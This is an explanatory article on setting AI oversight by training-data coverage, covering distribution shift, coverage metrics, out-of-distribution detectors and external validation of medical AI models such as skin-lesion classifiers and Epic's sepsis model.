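# Setting AI oversight by how far a system is used beyond its training data

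## What does it mean to set oversight by training coverage?

Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems into risk tiers and gives higher tiers more oversight, meaning more testing before sale, more documentation and more human checking in use. Most schemes assign tiers based on what people use a system for and how bad a failure would be. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) lists hiring, credit scoring and border control among the uses that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk. Under such a scheme, software that screens job applicants gets the same tier whether or not its makers trained it on applicants like those it will screen.

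Setting oversight by training coverage means basing it, wholly or partly, on how much of what a system encounters in use is represented in its training data. Coverage matters because of how these systems learn.

### How a model learns, and what a test score covers

Modern AI models get their rules from an optimisation procedure run on examples that developers collect, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process in deep learning, the method behind general-purpose AI. Data pass through layers of small connected processing units to produce an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the result. In an image model, the early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers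 combine into patterns such as faces. The model learns these features because they help on the training examples, not because an engineer chose them, and then uses them to analyse "new, similar data".

This approach depends heavily on what counts as "similar" to the training data. Training favours features that distinguish the training examples from one another and does not encourage a model to develop others. A model trained only on moles and melanomas, for example, may not learn the details that distinguish eczema from ringworm.

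Test scores have the same limit. Before release, developers run the model on examples it has not seen and count how often it is right. That score predicts performance in use only if the test cases and the real cases share a distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of moles and 40% of rashes. On a test set with nine moles to every rash, it scores 89.5%. In a clinic that sees three moles to every seven rashes, the same model scores 56.5%. A disease missing from the test set has zero weight in the average, so the score gives no information about how well the model classifies it.

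A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which its training data come. Training coverage is the extent to which the training data represent the conditions a system meets in use. Test coverage is the same measure for the data the developers used to evaluate the system. A coverage gap is the part of those conditions that the data leave out. Anyone describing a gap has to specify whether it is in the training data or the test data, because a developer can train on patients from forty countries and test on patients from one, or the reverse. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the training distribution would produce.

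Test coverage can depend on a single decision by the evaluators. The official test set of ISIC 2019, a public benchmark of skin images, has 8,238 images. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of them belong to an "unknown" category that never appears in the training set. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a system built for the eight known diagnoses, so its evaluators dropped the unknowns and scored it on the other 6,191. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but the score excludes about a quarter of the test set, including the images that are hardest for a system with only eight possible answers.

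Regulators usually see little beyond test coverage, because approval rules require evidence of performance, which comes from tests, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their training data private. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* reviewed the public documentation of a group of medical AI products and found nine that gave neither the locations nor the care settings where the makers had collected their training data. Regulators may have more information than the public. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) models an audit in which the company shows an outside auditor only a subset of its data, while a supervisory authority can access all of it. What regulators see therefore depends partly on what the law makes them ask for. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a little more than usual. Its order on skin-lesion software, published in the Federal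 Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), requires labels to describe the patient population used to train the algorithm, though such a description reveals much less than the data would.

### Four ways that use can depart from the data

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Each of the three classic kinds changes one part of the joint distribution of the input *x* (say, a photograph) and the outcome *y* (say, the true diagnosis) and holds another part fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) has the clearest definitions of the three.

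In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the chance of each outcome given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the lane counts drift from those in training.

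In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the frequencies of outcomes, *p*(*y*), change, but the way each outcome looks, *p*(*x*|*y*), does not. Suppose half of ringworm cases show a certain ring-shaped patch, compared with a tenth of eczema cases. In a clinic where 5% of these patients have ringworm and the rest have eczema, a patient with the patch has ringworm about 21% of the time, so the best answer is eczema. Where the two diseases are equally common, the figure is 83%, so the best answer for an identical picture is ringworm.

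In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, *p*(*y*|*x*), changes. In the traffic example, the same lane counts are now followed by a quite different build-up of cars over the next few minutes. This shift is hard for an overseer to notice because the inputs can look entirely familiar.

Wholly new categories are outcomes absent from the training data, like the unknowns in ISIC 2019. An ordinary classifier with eight diagnoses will assign one of them to a patient with a ninth disease. The plain descriptions are safer than the technical names here because papers classify this problem differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts it under concept shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift.

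A change of setting usually combines several of these changes, and some take more work to correct than others. If the only difference is how often each category occurs, developers can often recalibrate the model's outputs using an estimate of the new frequencies, but if there is a new category, they need examples of it.

### Domain, gap and openness

A scheme can base oversight on the application domain, which is the field or task in which people use a system. Many regimes use a narrower version, the intended use, which the maker declares and which determines the legal duties. A scheme can also base oversight on the coverage gap or on how open the environment is. These criteria are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because an unfamiliar setting often feels like a different use.

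Suppose developers train and test a classifier on a clinic's photographs of skin lesions to name the likely disease, and the clinic adopts it. Later a hospital in another country adopts the same software, though none of its patients appear in the data. The domain is the same, the declared use can be the same word for word, and a missed melanoma does the same harm. But the coverage gap is small at the clinic and large at the hospital, and an oversight scheme based only on domain and severity would treat both uses the same.

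*Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) tested an app called Skin Image Search on 123 images from a Kampala telehealth company. The app's makers estimated that 5–10% of its training images showed black skin. Its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 17% of the Ugandan images, compared with the 69.9% its makers had reported. It got none of the fungal cases right, which were the largest group in the sample. The exact size of the drop is unreliable because the sample was small and the reference diagnoses came from general practitioners looking at photographs. But the drop is so large that accuracy would still have fallen even if the estimate is well off.

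Kamulegeya and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of dark skin in the training data. Later work suggests that the mix of diseases matters at least as much. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco that it had not seen before. Its errors tracked certain types of condition and not the patients' demographics. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the disease mix of the development data, accuracy on clinicians' photographs rose from 74% to 84%. (Under 5% of the patients with a recorded skin type were in the two darkest groups, so the study is weak evidence about dark skin.)

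Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger change in disease mix in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They took a model trained on skin-cancer images, kept its internal features fixed, and fitted a simple new classifier on top for each task. Balanced accuracy, which counts every category equally, was 0.62 on the familiar cancer categories and 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes and infections, where random guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. Missing labels cannot explain the drop, because the new classifier was trained on the new labels; the features held little of the information needed to tell the new categories apart. Differences between skin tones were 0.10–0.18 with no consistent direction, but each tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. Both test collections came from the United States, so the study is only indirect evidence about moving a system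 to another country.

A regulator therefore needs a more precise description than "patients absent from the data". A rule that recorded only skin tone could pass a model whose training data lacked certain diseases. Coverage can also be partial. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that 37% of a separate set of dark-skin images fell outside what a model had learned from HAM10000, a standard collection of magnified lesion photographs, and attributes this partly to that collection's bias towards early, flat lesions. The training data also determine which patients are poorly covered. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, mentions an algorithm trained mostly on East Asian skin that did poorly on White American patients.

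Openness is also separate from training coverage. An environment is open when nobody can list or control in advance the situations that could arise in it. The usual way to keep a system out of such an environment is to state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it to work in. The term is widely used in automated driving, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues extend it to AI systems generally, with the physical and digital environment, location, users, task and data sources among its factors. But an ODD is only a declaration, so a maker can declare one far wider than the training data covers. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also want the system to warn the user or decline to answer when an input is rare in the training set or absent from it.

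Two skin products sit at different points on this scale. Skin Image Search is a free online service to which anyone can upload phone pictures of any patch of skin in any light. DERM, a classifier used in the English health service, works in a much more closed setting, on suspicious lesions that a family doctor has already referred and that are photographed through a special lens. A closed setting can still have a large coverage gap if many of its patients are of kinds missing from the training data, and an open service may happen to receive mostly pictures like its training data in a given month. But the open service has no assurance that the next month's pictures will be similar. Someone can list the conditions of a closed setting and check each against the data, but no such list would be complete for an open one.

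### Four roles for coverage in a rule

A rule that mentions training coverage can use it in four ways, whether the rule applies to medical software, aircraft or bank models.

Coverage can be a tier trigger, a fact about a system that moves it into a higher or lower risk tier. The skin classifier would then be in a stricter class in the foreign hospital than in its home clinic. The FDA's 2026 order instead moved a whole type of device, software that helps trained physicians assess suspicious lesions, from class III down to class II. Each product of that type is in the same class, however broad or narrow its training data.

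Coverage can instead shape the duties that apply within a tier, without changing the tier. The same order in the Federal Register requires clinical testing across age, body site and skin type, and labels that name any group for whom the maker has not validated the device. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends DERM for a three-year trial period on condition that a health professional also reviews the lesions of people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from white skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* supports the extra review because these patients make up few of the cases, even though DERM's results for them look similar so far.

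A limit on use forbids use outside stated conditions, or withdraws approval for it. The FDA (2024) set one for DermaSensor, a device for checking suspicious lesions. Doctors should not use it on lesions that suggest a rare skin cancer, because its makers had not tested it on those cancers. The FDA based this limit only on test coverage, regardless of the training data. Limits and duties can be hard to tell apart. NICE's condition on DERM effectively bans fully automated use for some patients, but it is better classed as a duty because doctors may still use the tool on them.

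The remaining role is the re-review trigger, a change after approval that requires a new assessment. For skin-lesion software, the FDA requires a new submission when the maker significantly changes the algorithm or makes a major change to the intended use. Neither trigger depends on coverage, so an unaltered algorithm can keep its clearance without another review when a clinic uses it on patients unlike those in its training data, however great the difference. The FDA's order does provide for surveillance after sale, which might detect a fall in accuracy, unless the agency decides that earlier data make it unnecessary. A trigger based on coverage would reopen the assessment when the patients changed, before anyone had counted the errors. NHS England comes closest to this by advising each new site to consider starting DERM with a second human reading, but this advice to hospitals does not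 change the approval.

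## How can the gap between training and deployment be measured?

A trigger that reopened an assessment when the patients changed would have to detect the change before anyone had counted the errors. Researchers have developed four kinds of measure that could do this. Some compare whole datasets, some count combinations of features, some divide an operational design domain (ODD) into bins and record which bins contain data, and some score each input while the system is running. Most of them don't need the correct answers from the new setting. This saves the work of collecting those answers, but it means they measure how unfamiliar the conditions are, not how often the system is wrong.

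### Distances between datasets

A distance measure takes two samples of inputs, one from the training data and one from the setting where the system will work, and gives one number for how much they differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved how such a number limits a model's error. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½*d* + *λ*

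The divergence, *d*, is the distance between the two distributions of inputs. The last term, *λ*, is the combined error of the best joint model, which is the model of the same type with the lowest sum of its error rate on the training distribution and its error rate in use.

Developers can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell which sample each input came from. Half the divergence is roughly 1 minus the sum of that classifier's error rates on the two samples. A classifier that guesses at random gets half of each sample wrong, so the estimate is zero. If it misclassifies 10% of a clinic's photographs and 10% of a hospital's, half the divergence is about 0.8. Developers can calculate this without a diagnosis for any photograph.

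The estimate may be high because of a harmless difference, such as a border that one camera adds to its pictures. It also underestimates the divergence in the bound, which is larger and is based on the inputs where two models of the same type could disagree. A guarantee would need an upper limit on that divergence, and computing one is intractable even for simple linear classifiers.

The bound is also very loose. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, 4√((2*D* log 2*m* + log(2/*δ*))/*m*), where *m* is the number of unlabelled inputs in each sample, *D* is a measure of how flexible the type of model is (its VC dimension), and 1 − *δ* is the confidence level. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using a classifier with a *D* of 1,601 and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. This makes the extra term 9 or 10, although an error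 rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type. Even without this term, which they left out, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than guessing. Still, classifiers trained on types of product estimated to be more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

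*λ* is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can check it without labels from the deployment setting. Suppose a hospital's photographs are indistinguishable from a clinic's, but the hospital's pathologists follow a different standard and give a fifth of all lesions a different label. The divergence is zero, but any single model must be wrong about that fifth in one place or the other, so *λ* is at least 0.2. This is concept shift, and a measure that uses only inputs, such as the photographs, cannot detect it. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled data from the new setting to estimate *λ* accurately would not need a model from elsewhere. They assumed *λ* was negligible for product reviews, which is reasonable because people praise books and kitchen appliances in much the same words. A regulator would need a similar argument for each AI product.

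With a modest number of labels, it is simpler to measure the error rate directly. If the true error rate is 20%, the rate measured on 200 randomly chosen cases will usually be within six percentage points of it. Measures of the distance between training and deployment data are therefore most useful before such labels exist, or where labels take years to arrive.

### Missing combinations of features

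Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, shows what is missing from the training data, which a single distance does not. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that most software failures are each caused by just one or two input values. Testers can therefore find most faults by trying every pair of values, without trying every possible input. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to compare a model's training data with the data it will be applied to.

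The analyst picks a few factors, divides each into a small number of values, and lists the pairs of values that occur in each dataset. The gap in training coverage is then:

pairs in the deployment data that the training data lack ÷ all pairs in the deployment data

Suppose a system reads medical scans, which are classified by 3 scanner makes, 4 age bands and 2 care settings. There are 12 possible pairs of make and age, 6 of make and setting, and 8 of age and setting, or 26 in total. If the deployment data contain 20 of these pairs and the training data lack 5 of the 20, the gap is 5/20, or 25%. The analyst also gets a list of the five missing pairs, which a developer can act on. For example, if the missing pairs are patients over 80 with each of the three makes and in each of the two settings, the training data contain nobody over 80.

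Counting pairs of values also finds gaps that checking single values would miss. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the example of a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Its training data lacked huskies in snow, and separate counts of huskies and snowy scenes would not reveal that gap.

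The measure also depends on direction. The same slides describe models that find aircraft in satellite images of California. Images from the north contained 98% of the combinations found in the south, while images from the south contained only 88% of those found in the north. The gap was therefore 2% for a model trained in the north and used in the south, and 12% for a model trained in the south and used in the north. Only the second model lost accuracy. The divergence in the Ben-David bound is the same in both directions, so it could not have distinguished the two cases. These results cover only one pair of regions.

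Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper with the same title as the slides, got a more troubling result. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of combinations in the rotated digits that were missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%. A rule based on that share would have treated a good system and a nearly useless one alike. The share of training combinations missing from the rotated digits did rise steadily, from 4% to 28%. But it measures conditions the system no longer meets, so it would also rise if someone used a broadly trained system for one narrow, familiar job.

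The measure was better at identifying risky images than risky settings. With the digits rotated 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training, compared with 18% of the images with at least one new pair. Both figures were far below its 99% accuracy on upright digits, so the network was often wrong even when every pair was familiar.

These results depended on which factors the researchers chose. The four factors were the digit itself, whether its shape has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and the image's position on a map that another network had learned from the upright digits. Without the last factor, coverage did not correlate with errors, because turning a digit hardly changes its loops or darkness. Cody and colleagues could find this out because they had the labels, but someone assessing a new deployment has to guess in advance which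 factors will matter. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) likewise notes that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage depends heavily on the dataset.

Simple counting also doesn't measure how often each combination appears. In the scanner example, the gap is 25% whether patients over 80 make up 1% or 60% of the patients the system is used on. Adding only three patients over 80 to the training data, one for each make of scanner and spread over both care settings, would bring the gap to zero. But a model learns by repetition, so a single example may have no effect on it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify this as the main difference from ordinary software, where a combination often needs to appear only once in testing to expose a fault. They developed measures that take frequency into account, but in their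 pilot study performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the frequencies of the combinations became more uneven, and adding data did not always help.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with SCAN, a test in which models translate simple commands into sequences of actions. How often the parts of a command had appeared in training, separately or in pairs, was only weakly related to whether the model got the command right. A measure based on how the model had arranged the concepts internally predicted this better in every setting compared, but computing it requires access to the model.

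### Coverage of an operational design domain

If a maker has declared an operational design domain (ODD), an analyst can measure coverage against it without a sample from deployment. Much of the recent work is in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that test data cover the whole ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for producing that evidence. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, tested the procedure on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

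The procedure starts from the ODD and a log of situations in which the system has run. The analyst merges closely related variables where this hides nothing relevant to safety, and then works out how the remaining variables depend on one another. Those dependencies show which combinations are impossible or harmless, and the analyst removes them. The last step is to cut each variable into bins and check which combinations of bins the log contains:

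coverage = remaining combinations with at least one logged situation ÷ all remaining combinations

The procedure requires a coverage of 1. Until coverage reaches that level, the procedure lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios. Because the log records tests, the result measures test coverage. The same calculation on the training data would give training coverage.

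VerticalCAS has five input variables: the difference in height between the two aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Binning these variables gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced these to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's climb rate and leaving out the previous advice. It then removed encounters that could not end in a collision. For example, with ten seconds left and a maximum climb rate of 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft can close a gap of about 530 feet, so aircraft more than about 630 feet apart cannot come within 100 feet of each other, the threshold for a near miss. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. That left 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than the 192,000.

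The log had 1.97 million rows, but they covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure was expected, since the team had run the simulations for other purposes, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage.

The 60% reduction, from 192,000 combinations to 76,416, is easier to defend than the earlier cut from 55 million to 192,000. The 60% reduction follows from how fast an aircraft can climb, while the earlier cut depends on a judgement that two of the variables do not matter for this check. The other aircraft always flew level in these simulations, so a maker could cover all 76,416 combinations without testing against an aircraft that climbs or descends.

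Stefani and colleagues warn that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A single logged situation is enough to cover a combination, even if the system gave the wrong advice, so coverage does not prove correct behaviour. They add that complete coverage of the inputs does not guarantee uniform coverage of the network's internal features, where very different inputs can end up close together.

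Covered bins can also contain data in the wrong proportions. The team's companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), examined this problem, also using 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS data. For the difference in height, the data filled about 90% of the bins. But most rows had the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other, while the team's target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. The team measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all bins of *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the share of cases a bin should contain and *Q* is the share it does contain. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here it was 1.04, and the team counts 0.5 or more as a fail.

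That grade is partly subjective. The team chose its own cut-offs because EASA has set none, and the target distribution was based on experts' assumptions, not records of real flights. The usual statistical check, a chi-squared test, did not help because with samples this large it rejects a match over even trivial differences. It rejected data on the time to closest approach that matched the target almost perfectly.

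The two papers also show why it matters to count combinations. Each of the three variables in the companion paper had between 64% and 100% of its bins filled, but only about 3% of the combinations of those variables were filled before the team removed any harmless encounters. The two papers use somewhat different ranges, but that can't explain such a large difference. Reporting coverage one variable at a time can therefore make a sparse dataset look nearly complete.

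Bins become impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten variables with ten bins each have ten billion combinations. Geometric methods avoid this by working with the data points directly. One such method uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. The hull gives a clear boundary but includes any gaps inside it. If the training data contain only patients in their twenties and eighties, the hull still includes a fifty-year-old. Hulls are also hard to compute when there are many variables. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) rejects them as a way to derive an operational design domain (ODD) from data because they can enclose conditions that are not part of the true domain.

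Density estimates handle the fifty-year-old better. They place a small bump on each data point and add up the bumps, so the total is low where there are few points. The result depends on the width of the bumps, since wide ones hide gaps in the data and narrow ones leave almost every new patient outside the covered region. Someone also has to decide how low the density can fall before a case counts as uncovered. Christensen and colleagues, whose method is closely related, chose what share of genuine cases they were willing to exclude by mistake, then used held-out data to set the cut-off. Chemists make a similar choice when they define the applicability domain of a model that predicts toxicity.

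### Detectors that run alongside the system

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input as it arrives and compares that score with a threshold. It could therefore trigger the warnings and refusals that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues ask for.

The simplest score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label. A skin image passes if the classifier gives eczema a probability of 97%, but triggers a warning if the classifier gives five diseases about 20% each. Other scores use the distance between the input's internal features and those of the training examples. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A stricter threshold would flag more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones.

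In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At the usual threshold, detectors based on the models' outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients had a disease missing from the training data, a detector with the same error rates would catch at most 8 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 980.

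Detection was even worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The detector missed more than 90% of the inputs from two other collections of text. But one of these collections has the same task and labels as the training data, so the model may have been able to handle many of the missed inputs even though they were unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues argue that tuning will not fix these failures, because the scores measure how well a model can decide between the labels it knows, not how unfamiliar an input is. A photograph that contains several of ImageNet's categories produces low confidence even though it is entirely familiar. Conversely, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

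Scores based on feature distance depend on what the model has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could pick out dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In the skin study by Kunwor and colleagues, features learned from cancers likewise contained little information about rashes.

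To find out how much a better detector could help, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector would have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups in the harder tests, and its error was still more than 5% with the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data. Larger models improve detection, but slowly. Developers can also include examples of unfamiliar inputs in training, which helps when later unfamiliar inputs resemble those examples. But in one experiment this also made the model more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images.

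A more direct approach would be to model the training distribution and flag any input that is improbable under it. However, the likelihood that an input came from another source also depends on how often that source would produce such an input, and the training data contain no information about that. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection improved as they deliberately made their model of the training data worse.

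Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, had already proved that no algorithm that sees only training data can get as close as desired to the best possible detector for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however much data it has. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. A faint red patch might be eczema, which is in the training data, or a disease that is not. The best decision depends on how common the other disease is and how often it causes such a patch, and the training data contain neither fact.

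Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result, which holds for some models of limited flexibility even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For the ordinary neural networks they studied, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. It is also learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere, and that different settings need different detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), an extended treatment, keeps the impossibility results.

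In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. The impossibility results apply to a demanding standard that requires one amount of data to be enough for every case in a class. If the amount can vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. This helps developers more than regulators, who could not set one amount of data that would be enough for every product.

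An overseer has reason to investigate when an alarm goes off, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the training data cover the conditions of use. Detection is most reliable for inputs that look obviously different from the training data, which people are also most likely to notice themselves.

### Proxies for openness

All these measures compare something recorded or declared with something else recorded or declared. Openness concerns situations that nobody has listed, so it has no direct measure. An overseer can only use proxies such as these:

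- How far recorded use extends beyond the declared ODD. In the companion paper on collision avoidance, the times to closest approach spanned 375% of the declared range and the speeds of the other aircraft spanned 469%. Many of the extra times came from rows logged after the aircraft had passed each other, so a high figure may only reflect how engineers kept the log or how narrowly they drew the ODD.
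- How often new combinations still appear. A standard statistical estimate, known as Good–Turing, uses the combinations that have occurred exactly once. If there are 300 of these in 10,000 logged cases, the chance that the next case brings a new combination is about 3%. In a closed setting this should fall towards zero. The estimate assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, which is least certain in an open environment.
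- How many of the ODD's variables have no known distribution. Stefani and colleagues mark a variable as undefined when real data, simulations, physical reasoning and expert knowledge all fail to supply one. Christensen and colleagues add that some relations between variables are almost impossible to define in advance, for instance when they depend on the weather. A count of undefined variables still leaves out any that nobody thought to include.
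- How often a detector raises an alarm. If the threshold passes 95% of familiar inputs, about 5% of cases should trigger an alarm in a familiar setting, and a lasting rise suggests that conditions have changed. The proxy has the detector's own weakness, because unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar do not raise the rate.
- Who can supply the inputs, and through what equipment. On both counts, Skin Image Search is more open than DERM. This sorts systems only roughly, but an overseer can check it before launch without any data from use.

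## Does a larger gap predict more failures?

A larger gap predicts more failures on average. Models usually make more errors in places that contributed nothing to their training data, but the increase varies so much between models and places that a gap is a weak predictor of how any one product will perform.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers test models at hospitals outside the development data, a procedure called external validation. They treat the new hospital itself as the gap and rarely calculate a distance or a coverage score. They usually measure performance there by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

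### Medical models at new hospitals

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 of the studies included a test at an outside hospital. The AUROC was 0.037 lower there on average, and about half of the models lost more than 0.05. Changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. However, 36 of the 84 studies relied entirely on two public American datasets, so the sample is narrower than it looks. Results in radiology are similar. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1.

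*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) found that AI detected 94% of fractures when researchers tested it on their own hospital's scans and 85% when the scans came from elsewhere. But the paper counted every test of a commercial product as external, so the two figures describe different sets of software. Pooled figures like these can therefore mix the effect of a new hospital with differences between products.

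Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, because a single commercial algorithm read every image and all the women were in one Swiss screening programme. An executive at the vendor told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Swiss sites used Siemens, GE and Philips machines. With the same cut-off for every machine, the algorithm flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens and GE images but only 65.7% of those on Philips images. Setting a separate cut-off for each machine raised the Philips figure to 77.1%. Part of the loss therefore occurred because the algorithm gave Philips images lower scores overall, which a hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses could correct. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so the true value of the 65.7% figure could be anywhere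 from about 48% to 81%.

The best-documented commercial models are those of Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. It trains them on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to many others. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled the outside tests of five of them:

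| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five models had been moved to new hospitals, yet one model's score barely fell and another's fell by 0.15. The readmission model's results also show that geography is a poor stand-in for coverage. The model scored 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, close to its American results. It scored 0.51, no better than guessing, among 467 patients at Duke University's medical school who were receiving intravenous or similar antibiotics outside hospital. A rule based on country would have flagged Lucerne but not the Duke patients.

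Epic's sepsis model is often cited as a case of AI failing outside its training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught only a third of sepsis cases. But Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians began to act on it. His team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after clinicians had intervened. Much of the drop may therefore reflect a change in what counted as a correct answer, which comparing patients' records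 would not have revealed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The improvement cannot all be attributed to tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its design.

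All four systems had tuned the model locally, which should have removed much of the training gap, but their scores still differed by 0.10. The two lowest scores came from university hospitals that treat the most complicated patients, whose sepsis more often begins after admission and is harder to predict. A model can make more errors on difficult cases that resemble its training data than on easy, unfamiliar ones.

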